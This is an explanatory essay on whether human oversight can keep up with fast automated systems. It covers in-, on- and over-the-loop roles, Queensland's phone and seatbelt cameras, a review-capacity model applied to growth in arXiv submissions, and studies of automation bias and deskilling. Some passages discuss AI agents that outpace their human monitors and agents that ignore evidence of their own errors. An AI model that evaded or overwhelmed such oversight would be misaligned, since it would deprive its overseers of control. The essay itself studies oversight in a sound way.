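# Can automation preserve human judgement when systems run faster than people and institutions can follow?

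## In what ways can a system outrun the people responsible for it?

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by people who can step in and change what it does. Banks, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices depend on it, because their software now flags suspect payments, marks shadows on scans, scores job seekers and photographs drivers in numbers no staff could match by hand. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes the overseer's work as monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and intervening where necessary. This work takes time, and organisations mostly buy automation to save time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to correct them.

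### Judging a case and signing it off

Human judgement means that a person forms a view of a case from its evidence and has the power to overrule the machine. A clerk who reads the file closely but must accept the computer's answer is not exercising judgement in this sense, and neither is a manager who can overturn any decision but sees only a score.

A decision right is the recognised authority to make, refuse, stop or reverse a decision. Different people can hold different parts of it. For example, an official can issue a fine and a magistrate can cancel it.

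Nominal review is approval by a person who did not, or could not, examine the case. It is hard to spot from outside because it leaves the same signature in the log as a careful reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) suggests asking whether the person who adopted a recommendation "exercised a judgement or a reflex", and whether they could actually have overridden it.

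Poland's public employment offices show how people can have authority over a system but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help each person got. Advisers could formally change the category, but according to an EDPS briefing, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The briefing takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to use both, and intentions that fit the role. Speed probably undermines the second condition first, because people don't have time to read the information available to them.

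### Three mismatches

A reaction-time mismatch arises when an event is over before a person can perceive it and act. A car's airbag, for example, has to fill within about a twentieth of a second, which is too fast for the driver to trigger it. Engineers decided years earlier how hard a crash must be before the airbag fires. In all remedies for this mismatch, people set limits in advance and the system acts, or halts, within them. The usual remedy is a circuit breaker, a rule that stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit.

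In a volume mismatch, a person could review any single case but not all of them. An example is a shared office inbox that receives two thousand messages a day. More readers, a filter, sampling or fewer messages would help, but each has drawbacks. The EDPS points out that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may live with an error that nobody notices.

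A rate-of-change mismatch, in which technology changes faster than people can revise laws, norms and institutions, is slower and easier to miss. Rental e-scooters appeared on the pavements of many cities before councils had decided where people could ride or park them. Council officers could see the scooters but had no rule to apply. Temporary rules can help, as can powers to adjust a rule without a new statute. Another option is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast people develop, adopt or operate a technology.

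A remedy for one of these problems does not solve the others. Extra staff cannot deploy an airbag in time, an automatic halt does not identify the serious complaint in an inbox, and inspecting scooters faster still leaves the council without a rule. Yet institutions tend to choose the same safeguard whatever the problem. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, calls human review, validation or approval the most commonly proposed protection for AI in high-stakes work.

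AI agents can cause all three mismatches at once. These programs use a language model to plan a step, carry it out, observe the result and repeat. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list among the dangers oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". They think safe use depends mainly on whether an organisation's governance can keep pace. Darapaneni and colleagues consider it inherently impossible for a person to approve each action in a long task.

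### What bodies and institutions can manage

Simple reaction time is the least time a person needs to respond to a signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 New Zealand adults press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting equipment delays, and it rose by about half a millisecond with each year of age. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers roughly six metres in that time. Responding usually takes longer outside such a test, because the participants had practised, knew what was coming and had only one possible response. Even so, they missed about three targets in a hundred during the four-minute test. Machines have become faster since the late nineteenth century, but Woods and colleagues concluded that people today react about as quickly as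 those Francis Galton tested then.

Other limits affect reviewing more than reacting. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold about four separate items in working memory at once. Attention to rare events fades quickly. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watching a dial for occasional irregular jumps began to miss more of them within half an hour. Adults also need at least seven hours of sleep, so round-the-clock monitoring requires shifts. Staffing one desk takes more than four people working forty-hour weeks, even before allowing for leave.

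Institutions have limits too. Their staff have limited hours, and training takes up some of them. The EDPS wants reviewers to learn how the system works, study examples of its failures and know how to take back control, which leaves less time for reviewing cases. Hearings and appeals need notice, evidence and an available court date. Legislatures sit on fixed days and take bills in turn. People can change these limits, unlike the speed of a nerve, but some delays serve a purpose. An accused person, for example, uses the weeks before a hearing to find a lawyer and gather evidence.

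### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person over the loop sets the rules and reviews overall results.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, it was to authorise grave actions; and in machine learning, it was to give the model corrections to learn from. A company that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these roles.

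According to Darapaneni and colleagues, human approval of each decision (in the loop) gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the caseload grows. Human monitoring (on the loop) keeps the system quick but relies on vigilance, which declines over time. Human review (over the loop) can handle almost any volume but finds harm to individuals late. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining these positions according to the stakes, for instance by requiring case-by-case approval only for loans above a certain value.

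The terms for human oversight are not settled. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) takes the term "human in command" from 2019 European Union guidance. It refers to people who keep ultimate authority over a system, which is close to being over the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) counts periodic, after-the-fact review as a form of being on the loop, and expects such review to become more common because it scales better than watching in real time.

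A person's position in the loop also doesn't show how much they contribute. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, grade setups by what a human answer can change, and illustrate the grades with a route planner. If the planner offers one route and the user can only take it or ignore it, the setup is "trivial monitoring". If it offers several and the user picks one, the human acts at the endpoint. If it asks about the purpose of the trip, adjusts, asks again and perhaps ends by suggesting the train, the human is involved throughout. An official who can only issue or drop a proposed fine seems to belong in the lowest grade, although the usual vocabulary puts that official in the loop. However, the grades measure influence on the computation, and the power to drop a fine matters a good deal to the driver who would have paid it.

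*Humanwashing* (2026) argues for abandoning the metaphor because it hides what the person does. It cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This finding is about performance and doesn't settle who should have the authority to refuse.

Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that having people in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to having people on the loop. One, from the energy industry, wanted to start with a human in the loop and gradually relax that control as confidence grew. Defence surveillance was an exception to the expected shift, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

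### One photograph, from camera to court

A high-throughput monitoring or reporting system takes in far more events than its staff could review, picks out a small share and passes those to people who can act. In a well-documented example from Queensland, Australia, roadside cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and software looks for drivers holding phones and for missing or incorrectly worn seatbelts. The 2024 figures below come from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

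| Stage | Cases in 2024 | Decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and software filter | 208.4 million assessments | The software drops a case or raises an alert |
| First review, at the company that runs the cameras | 2.7 million | One person drops the case or refers it |
| Second review, at the state revenue office | 137,000 | Two people decide whether to issue a fine |
| Fine | 114,000 | The driver pays, names another driver or contests it |
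| Appeal | | The revenue office can withdraw the fine; a magistrate can overturn it |

The people reviewing the pictures are limited by volume rather than reaction time, since the pictures can wait. Checking all 208.4 million by eye, at five seconds each, would take about 180 people a year, assuming each works 1,600 hours. The filter removed 98.7 per cent of that work.

The camera system also took over the authority to dismiss cases. According to the Queensland Government's public information page *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, it deletes images in which the software finds no possible offence, without further analysis. A mistake here does the driver no harm, because it lets an offender go, but in breast cancer screening a wrongly dismissed case could be fatal.

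People later in the process do reject cases. The company's reviewers rejected about 95 per cent of the cases the software flagged, and roughly one in six of those that reached the revenue office ended without a fine. These rates show that people were not approving everything automatically, but they are weaker evidence about the cases that went through. Brown and Raj (2026), in *Harnessing AI*, a critical study of the seatbelt fines, object that the company's reviewers apply unpublished rules and that nobody has published error rates for the system. They also contend that reviewers who cannot see the belt crossing a passenger's shoulder must treat it as lying under the arm, even if they cannot see it there either. If that is right, a default has replaced judgement in the very cases that need it, even though a person still reviews them.

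The Queensland Revenue Office's *About fines in Queensland* explains that a driver has 28 days to pay a fine, transfer it or dispute it in court. The driver can also ask the office for a review, though Brown and Raj found that seatbelt notices do not mention this option. Going to court takes two appearances, probably months apart. The law presumes that the camera was working correctly, and a driver who challenges this and loses may have to pay $8,000 to $12,000 for the company's expert witnesses, compared with a fine of $1,251. Many people who doubt their fine will sensibly pay it. The resulting guilty outcomes then help the transport department defend the system's accuracy, so an appeal process that few can afford also distorts the evidence about the earlier stages.

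Some decision rights apply to the whole system rather than a single case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and uses radiology to illustrate both levels. A radiologist overrides one wrong reading and corrects the report. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. In Queensland, the transport department audits the software's results weekly and holds the contract with the company.

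Rules for this level came late. The cameras began producing seatbelt fines in November 2021, but the state did not issue its AI governance policy until September 2024. A year later, the Queensland Audit Office found that the transport department had still not completed the full ethical risk assessment the policy requires. The cameras therefore also had a rate-of-change mismatch, which adding more photograph reviewers would not have fixed.

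### Does automation protect judgement or empty it?

Automation can protect judgement by removing work that doesn't need it. Looking at 200 million pictures of law-abiding motorists, for example, takes no judgement. Someone who receives forty doubtful cases instead of four thousand obvious ones can read each one properly. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* expects AI to handle much of the routine checking and free people to define what a product should be, which he thinks will stay human work.

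The opposing view is that automation reduces human judgement to a formality, because people can no longer examine the cases it leaves to them. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, quoted by the EDPS, that an organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that the problem is worse with general-purpose AI. An officer using a narrow tool only has to decide whether its output makes sense in a wider context that the officer knows. When the system does the analysis itself, real oversight takes the same time, attention and expertise that the organisation hoped to save. Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output over contrary evidence, makes the check even easier to skip.

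The argument is strongest where checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, as with a long intelligence summary. It is much weaker for a clear photograph of a seatbelt. Much also depends on whether managers use the hours that automation saves for the remaining cases, or cut staff and raise the targets. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income welfare recipients had declared and sent debt notices where the two differed. Its staff had the power to override the system and, in theory, understood enough to do so. But management told them to put throughput ahead of accuracy, and many passed the notices without a proper review.

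## How much can people review before checking becomes a formality?

Careful review takes hours, and an institution has only so many of them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

Review capacity, C, is the number of reviewer hours available in a given period. The work needs V × L hours, where V is the number of items that arrive for review in that period and L is the reviewer hours each one needs. Both L and C assume the depth of review that the institution requires. If V × L is greater than C, some of the review becomes a formality.

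Suppose a licensing office receives 500 applications a month and each takes two hours to review properly, for a total of 1,000 hours. If the reviewers have 2,000 hours a month between them, they can review up to 1,000 applications properly in that time.

The limit depends heavily on who decides what reviewing an application "properly" means. A manager could declare that ten minutes per application is enough, which would put the office far below its limit without anyone reading more carefully. So the inequality is useful only if the institution sets the required depth of review for reasons other than the size of the backlog.

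### Past the limit

Now suppose 2,000 applications arrive in a month. They need 4,000 hours of review, twice what the office has. Reviewers can read half of them in full and approve the rest unread, or they can spend one hour on each instead of two. Either way, they will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

The number of errors that get through is Vp(1 − d), where p is the chance that an item contains an error and d is the chance that review catches it. The table below assumes that one application in twenty contains a serious error, that a full review catches 80 per cent of these, and that the overloaded office approves half its applications unread.

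| | 1,000 applications | 2,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Errors submitted (Vp) | 50 | 100 |
| Share caught (d) | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught (Vpd) | 40 | 40 |
| Errors missed (Vp(1 − d)) | 10 | 60 |

Applications doubled, but missed errors rose sixfold. The office still catches 40 errors a month, so someone would have to recheck approved applications to notice that it is missing more.

More accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve this. In an example from Naito, AI helps developers send an agency three times as many applications, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

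### What patent examiners do with less time

Patent offices provide some of the best evidence that less time makes review worse. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. According to Naito, they reported in a 2017 paper in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* that after promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

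Examiners might search less after promotion because they already know the field, but this would not explain why the patents became less valid. The study is weaker evidence about the size of the effect elsewhere, since judges and journal referees work under different rules.

Institutions can also make people wait longer for a decision. In a 2009 study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office, which Naito also cites, Dietmar Harhoff and Stefan Wagner found that examination took longer when the office had more work on hand at the time of filing. A queue can keep reviews thorough, but it keeps growing as long as work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it.

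### Why load overtakes capacity

Naito's main result concerns how the reviewing load grows. If the number of items grows by 20 per cent a year and the time per item by 8 per cent, the load grows by about 30 per cent a year, because 1.20 × 1.08 ≈ 1.30. This growth compounds, but hiring usually doesn't. An office might add the same number of reviewers every year.

Let W₀ and C₀ be the load and capacity at the start, g the yearly growth of the load, and a the share of the original capacity that the office adds each year. After t years:

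W(t) = W₀(1 + g)^t

C(t) = C₀(1 + at)

If s = C₀/W₀ is the initial slack, the load reaches capacity when (1 + g)^t = s(1 + at). Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

t × ln(1 + g) = ln(s) + ln(1 + at)

The left side starts at zero and rises by the same amount every year. The right side starts higher because the office has spare capacity, but each year of hiring adds less to it than the year before. A straight line that starts below a flattening curve must cross it exactly once. The load therefore eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity the office had and however many reviewers it adds each year.

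The licensing office starts with a slack of 2. Suppose its load grows by 30 per cent a year and it adds a tenth of its original capacity annually:

| Year | Load (hours a month) | Capacity (hours a month) | Share of load it can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | All |
| 2 | 1,690 | 2,400 | All |
| 4 | 2,856 | 2,800 | 98% |
| 6 | 4,827 | 3,200 | 66% |
| 8 | 8,157 | 3,600 | 44% |
| 10 | 13,786 | 4,000 | 29% |

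Without hiring, the office would have reached its limit after 2.6 years. With hiring, it gets there after 3.9.

The proposition is a reason to worry only when the load grows quickly, because "finite time" can still be very long. If the load grew by only 2 per cent a year, the same office would have about 185 years.

### Hiring more people or slowing the growth

At 30 per cent annual growth, the load doubles every 2.6 years, so the office would have to double its capacity every 2.6 years to keep up. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load would delay the problem by only 11.4 years. Hiring, training and one-off cuts give only temporary relief because they raise capacity or reduce the load without slowing its growth.

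Slower growth in the load multiplies the time an office has left before it reaches its limit. With no hiring, cutting growth from 30 to 15 per cent a year makes that time about 1.9 times as long. An office with ten years left would gain almost nine more, whereas doubling its staff at the original growth rate would add only 2.6. If the load stops growing, the office never reaches its limit. Slower growth also makes later hiring more effective, because at 15 per cent each doubling of staff adds five years.

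However, an office that is about to hit its limit should hire first. With one year left, halving the growth rate in this way gains less than eleven months. The two options are about equal when three years remain. If an office is already overloaded, its shortage will still worsen under slower growth, only less quickly.

### Is the inflow really growing?

The evidence is strongest for scientific papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Their program estimated from the words in each abstract whether a language model had helped write it, and they treated an author's first flagged abstract as the start of AI use. After that point, these authors posted more papers than similar authors with no flagged papers: 36 per cent more on arXiv (mostly physics,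 mathematics and computing), 53 per cent more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 per cent more on SSRN (social science).

Naito quotes a range of 23.7 to 89.3 per cent from the same study. The lowest subgroup figure is for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries who posted on arXiv, and the highest is for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions who posted on bioRxiv. The data end in June 2024, and Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increases.

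The figures are probably too high. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that someone who posts ten papers in a month gives the AI detector ten chances to flag one. The first flagged paper, which is taken as the start of AI use, therefore tends to fall in a busy month. The month before had no flagged papers by definition, so it was probably quieter, and output would seem to jump even if AI had no effect. To test this, they instead flagged abstracts containing the words "data", "paper" or "find". Output appeared to rise by about 45 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when they used an AI detector.

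In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but argue that it explains only part of the increase. They used papers from 2023 to identify researchers who used AI, then compared those researchers' output in early 2024 with early 2022. Output had risen by 17 or 25 per cent, depending on how strict the detector was. The same test on years before ChatGPT found almost no change. The comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed between 2022 and 2024 could have contributed. A more cautious method with a control group found an increase of about 7 per cent.

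I think the smaller figures are a safer guide, but they still describe a one-time increase for each author, not annual growth.

 Total submissions are better evidence, because nobody has to guess who used AI.

According to arXiv's own counts, reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the archive received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by just under 10 per cent a year for the first eight years, then by 40 per cent a year for the next two. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

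Contaldi (2026) found that submissions outside computer science grew by about 8 per cent a year until November 2025, close to the historical rate. Any help chatbots gave individual authors had no visible effect on these totals. Growth sped up soon after companies released AI agents that could carry out long tasks on their own. Mathematics papers outside computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

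The timing doesn't prove that agents were responsible, but the pattern across fields is consistent with that explanation. Annual growth in submissions rose from 4 to 22 per cent in theoretical particle physics, which people can do at a desk, but slowed in experimental particle physics. Contaldi used an agent for the study itself and had a full draft in under four hours, when the work would normally have taken at least a week. Submission counts don't measure the quality of the extra papers.

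In October 2026 arXiv began limiting each person to two new papers a month. Naito treats such limits as a way to stop volume from growing, but that assumes a stable number of submitters. Contaldi found that about two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from an increase in the number of authors. Submissions reached another record that October, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is early to judge the policy, but a limit per person cannot stop growth that comes from new people.

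Avasthi (2026) objects to the limit for a different reason, which is that the amount of science on record then depends on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. This is also a fair criticism of the inequality, which counts each paper only as a burden and ignores what readers might gain from it.

The evidence from patents is weaker. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito takes this figure from a March 2026 article in the Japanese trade publication Nikkei xTECH, and says the trade press linked the increase to AI drafting. We can't tell from a single month whether filings are growing steadily or jumped once.

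AI is also writing reviews. An estimated 21 per cent of the reviews submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. Both Naito and Contaldi take this estimate from a November 2025 news article in *Nature*. It does not measure how many papers were submitted, but it suggests that some reviewers are coping with their workload by leaving the judgement to AI.

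### Where the model fits

Naito acknowledges assuming the model's parameters rather than estimating them. The simulation drew 100,000 random combinations of these parameters. Load began at 10 to 50 per cent of capacity, volume grew by 10 to 27 per cent a year, time per item grew by 10 to 40 per cent, and the institution added 10 to 20 per cent of its original capacity each year. In the median case, load exceeded capacity in year five.

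That result depends heavily on the growth in time per item, which we have no direct evidence for. At the midpoints of all four ranges, the load reaches capacity after a little over four years, but if time per item stays constant, it takes nearly fourteen.

Reviews may take longer for at least two reasons. Readers who don't know where a passage came from may have to work out whether it reports a measurement, an opinion or a guess. Reviewers also can no longer take polished prose as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing used to be associated with a better chance of publication, but among AI-assisted papers it was associated with a worse one. Neither reason shows how much longer reviews now take.

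The model also applies only to institutions where errors can cause serious harm, a person or organisation must answer for those errors, and no mechanical check can settle whether an item is correct. Most importantly, anyone must be able to submit items. Patent offices, courts and journals fit this description.

In a hospital with a fixed caseload, AI can read scans faster but does not increase the number of patients, so extra staff and better tools may be enough for people to keep up with the checking. The same is probably true of Queensland's traffic cameras, because the number of photographs depends on the traffic and on how many cameras the state installs. In mathematics, a computer can do part of the checking if a proof is written in a formal language, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the paper claims.

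### Could AI make review grow just as fast?

The strongest objection is that review capacity may compound too. The technology that helps people write more applications could also help reviewers read them, and it could improve every year. If capacity grows at a compound rate h, the load overtakes it only if the load's growth rate, g, is greater than h. With a slack of 2, load growth of 30 per cent a year and capacity growth of 20 per cent, the office reaches its limit in 8.7 years. If capacity also grows by 30 per cent, the office never reaches its limit.

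Naito replies that AI tools raise a reviewer's output by only a limited factor. A person who is accountable for a decision has to check the AI's verification, and some work remains even when the AI is right, such as writing a reasoned rejection. Suppose tools could take over all but twenty minutes of a two-hour review. Capacity would rise sixfold, enough to keep up with 30 per cent annual growth for 6.8 years. After that, only shortening the remaining twenty minutes would help.

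The disagreement is therefore about whether the human part of a review has a minimum length. A reviewer could trust a checking tool with a known error rate without rechecking every result, just as a nurse trusts a thermometer that someone has tested. But applicants can use AI to rewrite a submission until it passes the tool, so an error rate measured last year may not hold this year.

Evidence on AI checking AI is mixed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. But the researchers concluded that an independent AI judge reading the neglected evidence could have caught many of the errors. They studied only failures, so the figures do not show how often agents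 catch their mistakes.

Institutions could provide better evidence by measuring reviewers' time and accuracy over several years. They could plant known errors among real submissions, as Naito suggests for audits, and record how many the reviewers catch and how long they spend on each item. The planted errors would need to come from current AI tools to be as hard to spot as real ones.

If submissions grow by 30 per cent a year and staff numbers stay the same, the time per item has to fall by about 23 per cent a year. A two-hour review would shrink to less than nine minutes after ten years. If reviewers still caught as many of the planted errors at that speed, the objection would succeed. If review times stopped falling, or fell only because reviewers missed more errors, AI would have given the institution some time without removing the limit on how much it can review.

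## Do people still judge for themselves when a machine has answered first?

A person with enough time to review a case may still not judge it independently. After watching a system for hours, people may stop noticing its errors (the vigilance decrement). They may accept its answer against the evidence if they see that answer first (automation bias), and after relying on it for years they may no longer know enough to disagree (deskilling).

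### Watching for rare events

Norman Mackworth designed his clock test to find out why wartime radar operators missed signals late in a shift. In the test, which he published in 1948, a pointer moved one small step each second for two hours, and volunteers had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15 per cent of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The jumps were as easy to see at the end as at the start, so the volunteers missed more of them because their attention had lapsed. Their performance declined much less if they rested every other half hour, or if someone told them after each jump whether they had caught it.

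Mackworth's volunteers had to find the signal themselves, but most overseers today have software that finds it and proposes what to do, which makes a different mistake more likely.

### Following the machine's answer

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, like a driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

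Complacency is the related habit of checking a system less because it has worked well so far. This is often sensible. If a tool is right 999 times in 1,000, checking every answer may not be worth the effort. But people who check less are less likely to notice when the tool gets worse.

An experiment on breast X-rays shows how large the effect can be. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each image, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

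| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these images wrong. A real product might be wrong less often, and radiologists who had used it for months might know its weaknesses. The figures therefore show how strongly a suggestion can sway an expert, but not how often this happens in a hospital.

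Explaining the machine's answer may not help much. In another experiment, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent. When the researchers added explanations, accuracy was 63.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. She pointed out that it is odd to ask operators to check a machine that outperforms them.

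Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skill in both manual control and diagnosis. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. The operator also has to work out what has gone wrong before deciding whether to shut the plant down or try to recover. Both skills come from practice and fade without it, so an operator who has only watched for several years may be a novice again.

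Machines handle ordinary conditions, so the operator usually has to step in when something unusual is happening, with little recent practice even at the ordinary work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

This argument is about how people acquire and lose skill, but it doesn't give a rate of loss. It also concerns people who control a process by hand. Experiments would need to test whether it applies to a doctor reading a scan or a programmer reading code.

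### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

The most direct test of whether doctors notice a failing AI is *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026). In the study, 48 physicians in Germany listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and judged each one normal or abnormal. An AI gave its own answer for each recording, and the physicians were told in the instructions that it had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier testing.

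The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that they got steadily worse. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different heartbeat, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing. The idea is that people who have already committed to an answer will treat the machine's answer as further evidence rather than as their starting point.

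Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block the physicians did worse than the AI, so they must have overruled it on some recordings where it was right. In the later blocks they caught some of the AI's errors but adopted others, so they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working unaided.

The physicians who answered first did no better or worse overall than the others, but in the last block they scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the others. Half the recordings were normal, so tossing a coin would have scored about 50 per cent. With 24 people in each group, the gap could be partly chance, so it is not enough to conclude that answering first does harm.

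The physicians' first answers, though, did not become less accurate as the AI got worse, so they could still hear the difference between a healthy heart and a murmur. In the last block they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18. Anyone who had noticed that the AI was always wrong at the end could have scored full marks by giving the opposite answer.

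As the AI became less accurate, the physicians lost some confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own first answers began to fall before trust in the AI did. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while its accuracy fell from 90 per cent to zero. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led physicians to doubt their own hearing instead of the machine.

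A laboratory task like this one has two advantages over clinic records. Each recording has a known correct answer, and the researchers decided when the AI would fail. Because everyone did the blocks in the same order, tiredness could in principle explain the decline. However, both tiredness and the mismatched pictures should have affected the first answers as well.

The trial cannot show how often doctors would miss a failing AI at work. They would normally have a patient in front of them, whose pulse, history and other test results might contradict the machine and make a fault easier to notice. But a real fault might be subtler than a collapse from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, and the interruptions and time pressure of a clinic would make it harder to notice. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results.

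### Confident about broken code

People also miss errors when they are checking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes code directly into a file. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it failed an automatic check, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

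One task was to add up a club member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The example supplied with the task might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. The researchers traced where the others went wrong:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
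|---|---|
| Tasks with a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect in other ways. The most common failure was checking the wrong thing. Many participants reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own work without telling it what to look for. In five tasks, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

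Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. An institution would therefore learn little by asking reviewers to rate their own certainty. Time spent was a better predictor, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped everyone, because finding and repairing a defect takes time.

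A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its check, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, since the second figure comes from six people.

No group in the study wrote the code by hand, so the study can't show that people overlook more in an agent's work than in their own. The defects also varied in difficulty. Participants fixed the one in the billing task 75 per cent of the time, but one in another task only 8 per cent. One participant said they checked less because the tasks felt low-stakes, and routine cases may feel the same way to someone who reviews hundreds of them.

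### Do experts lose their skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after.

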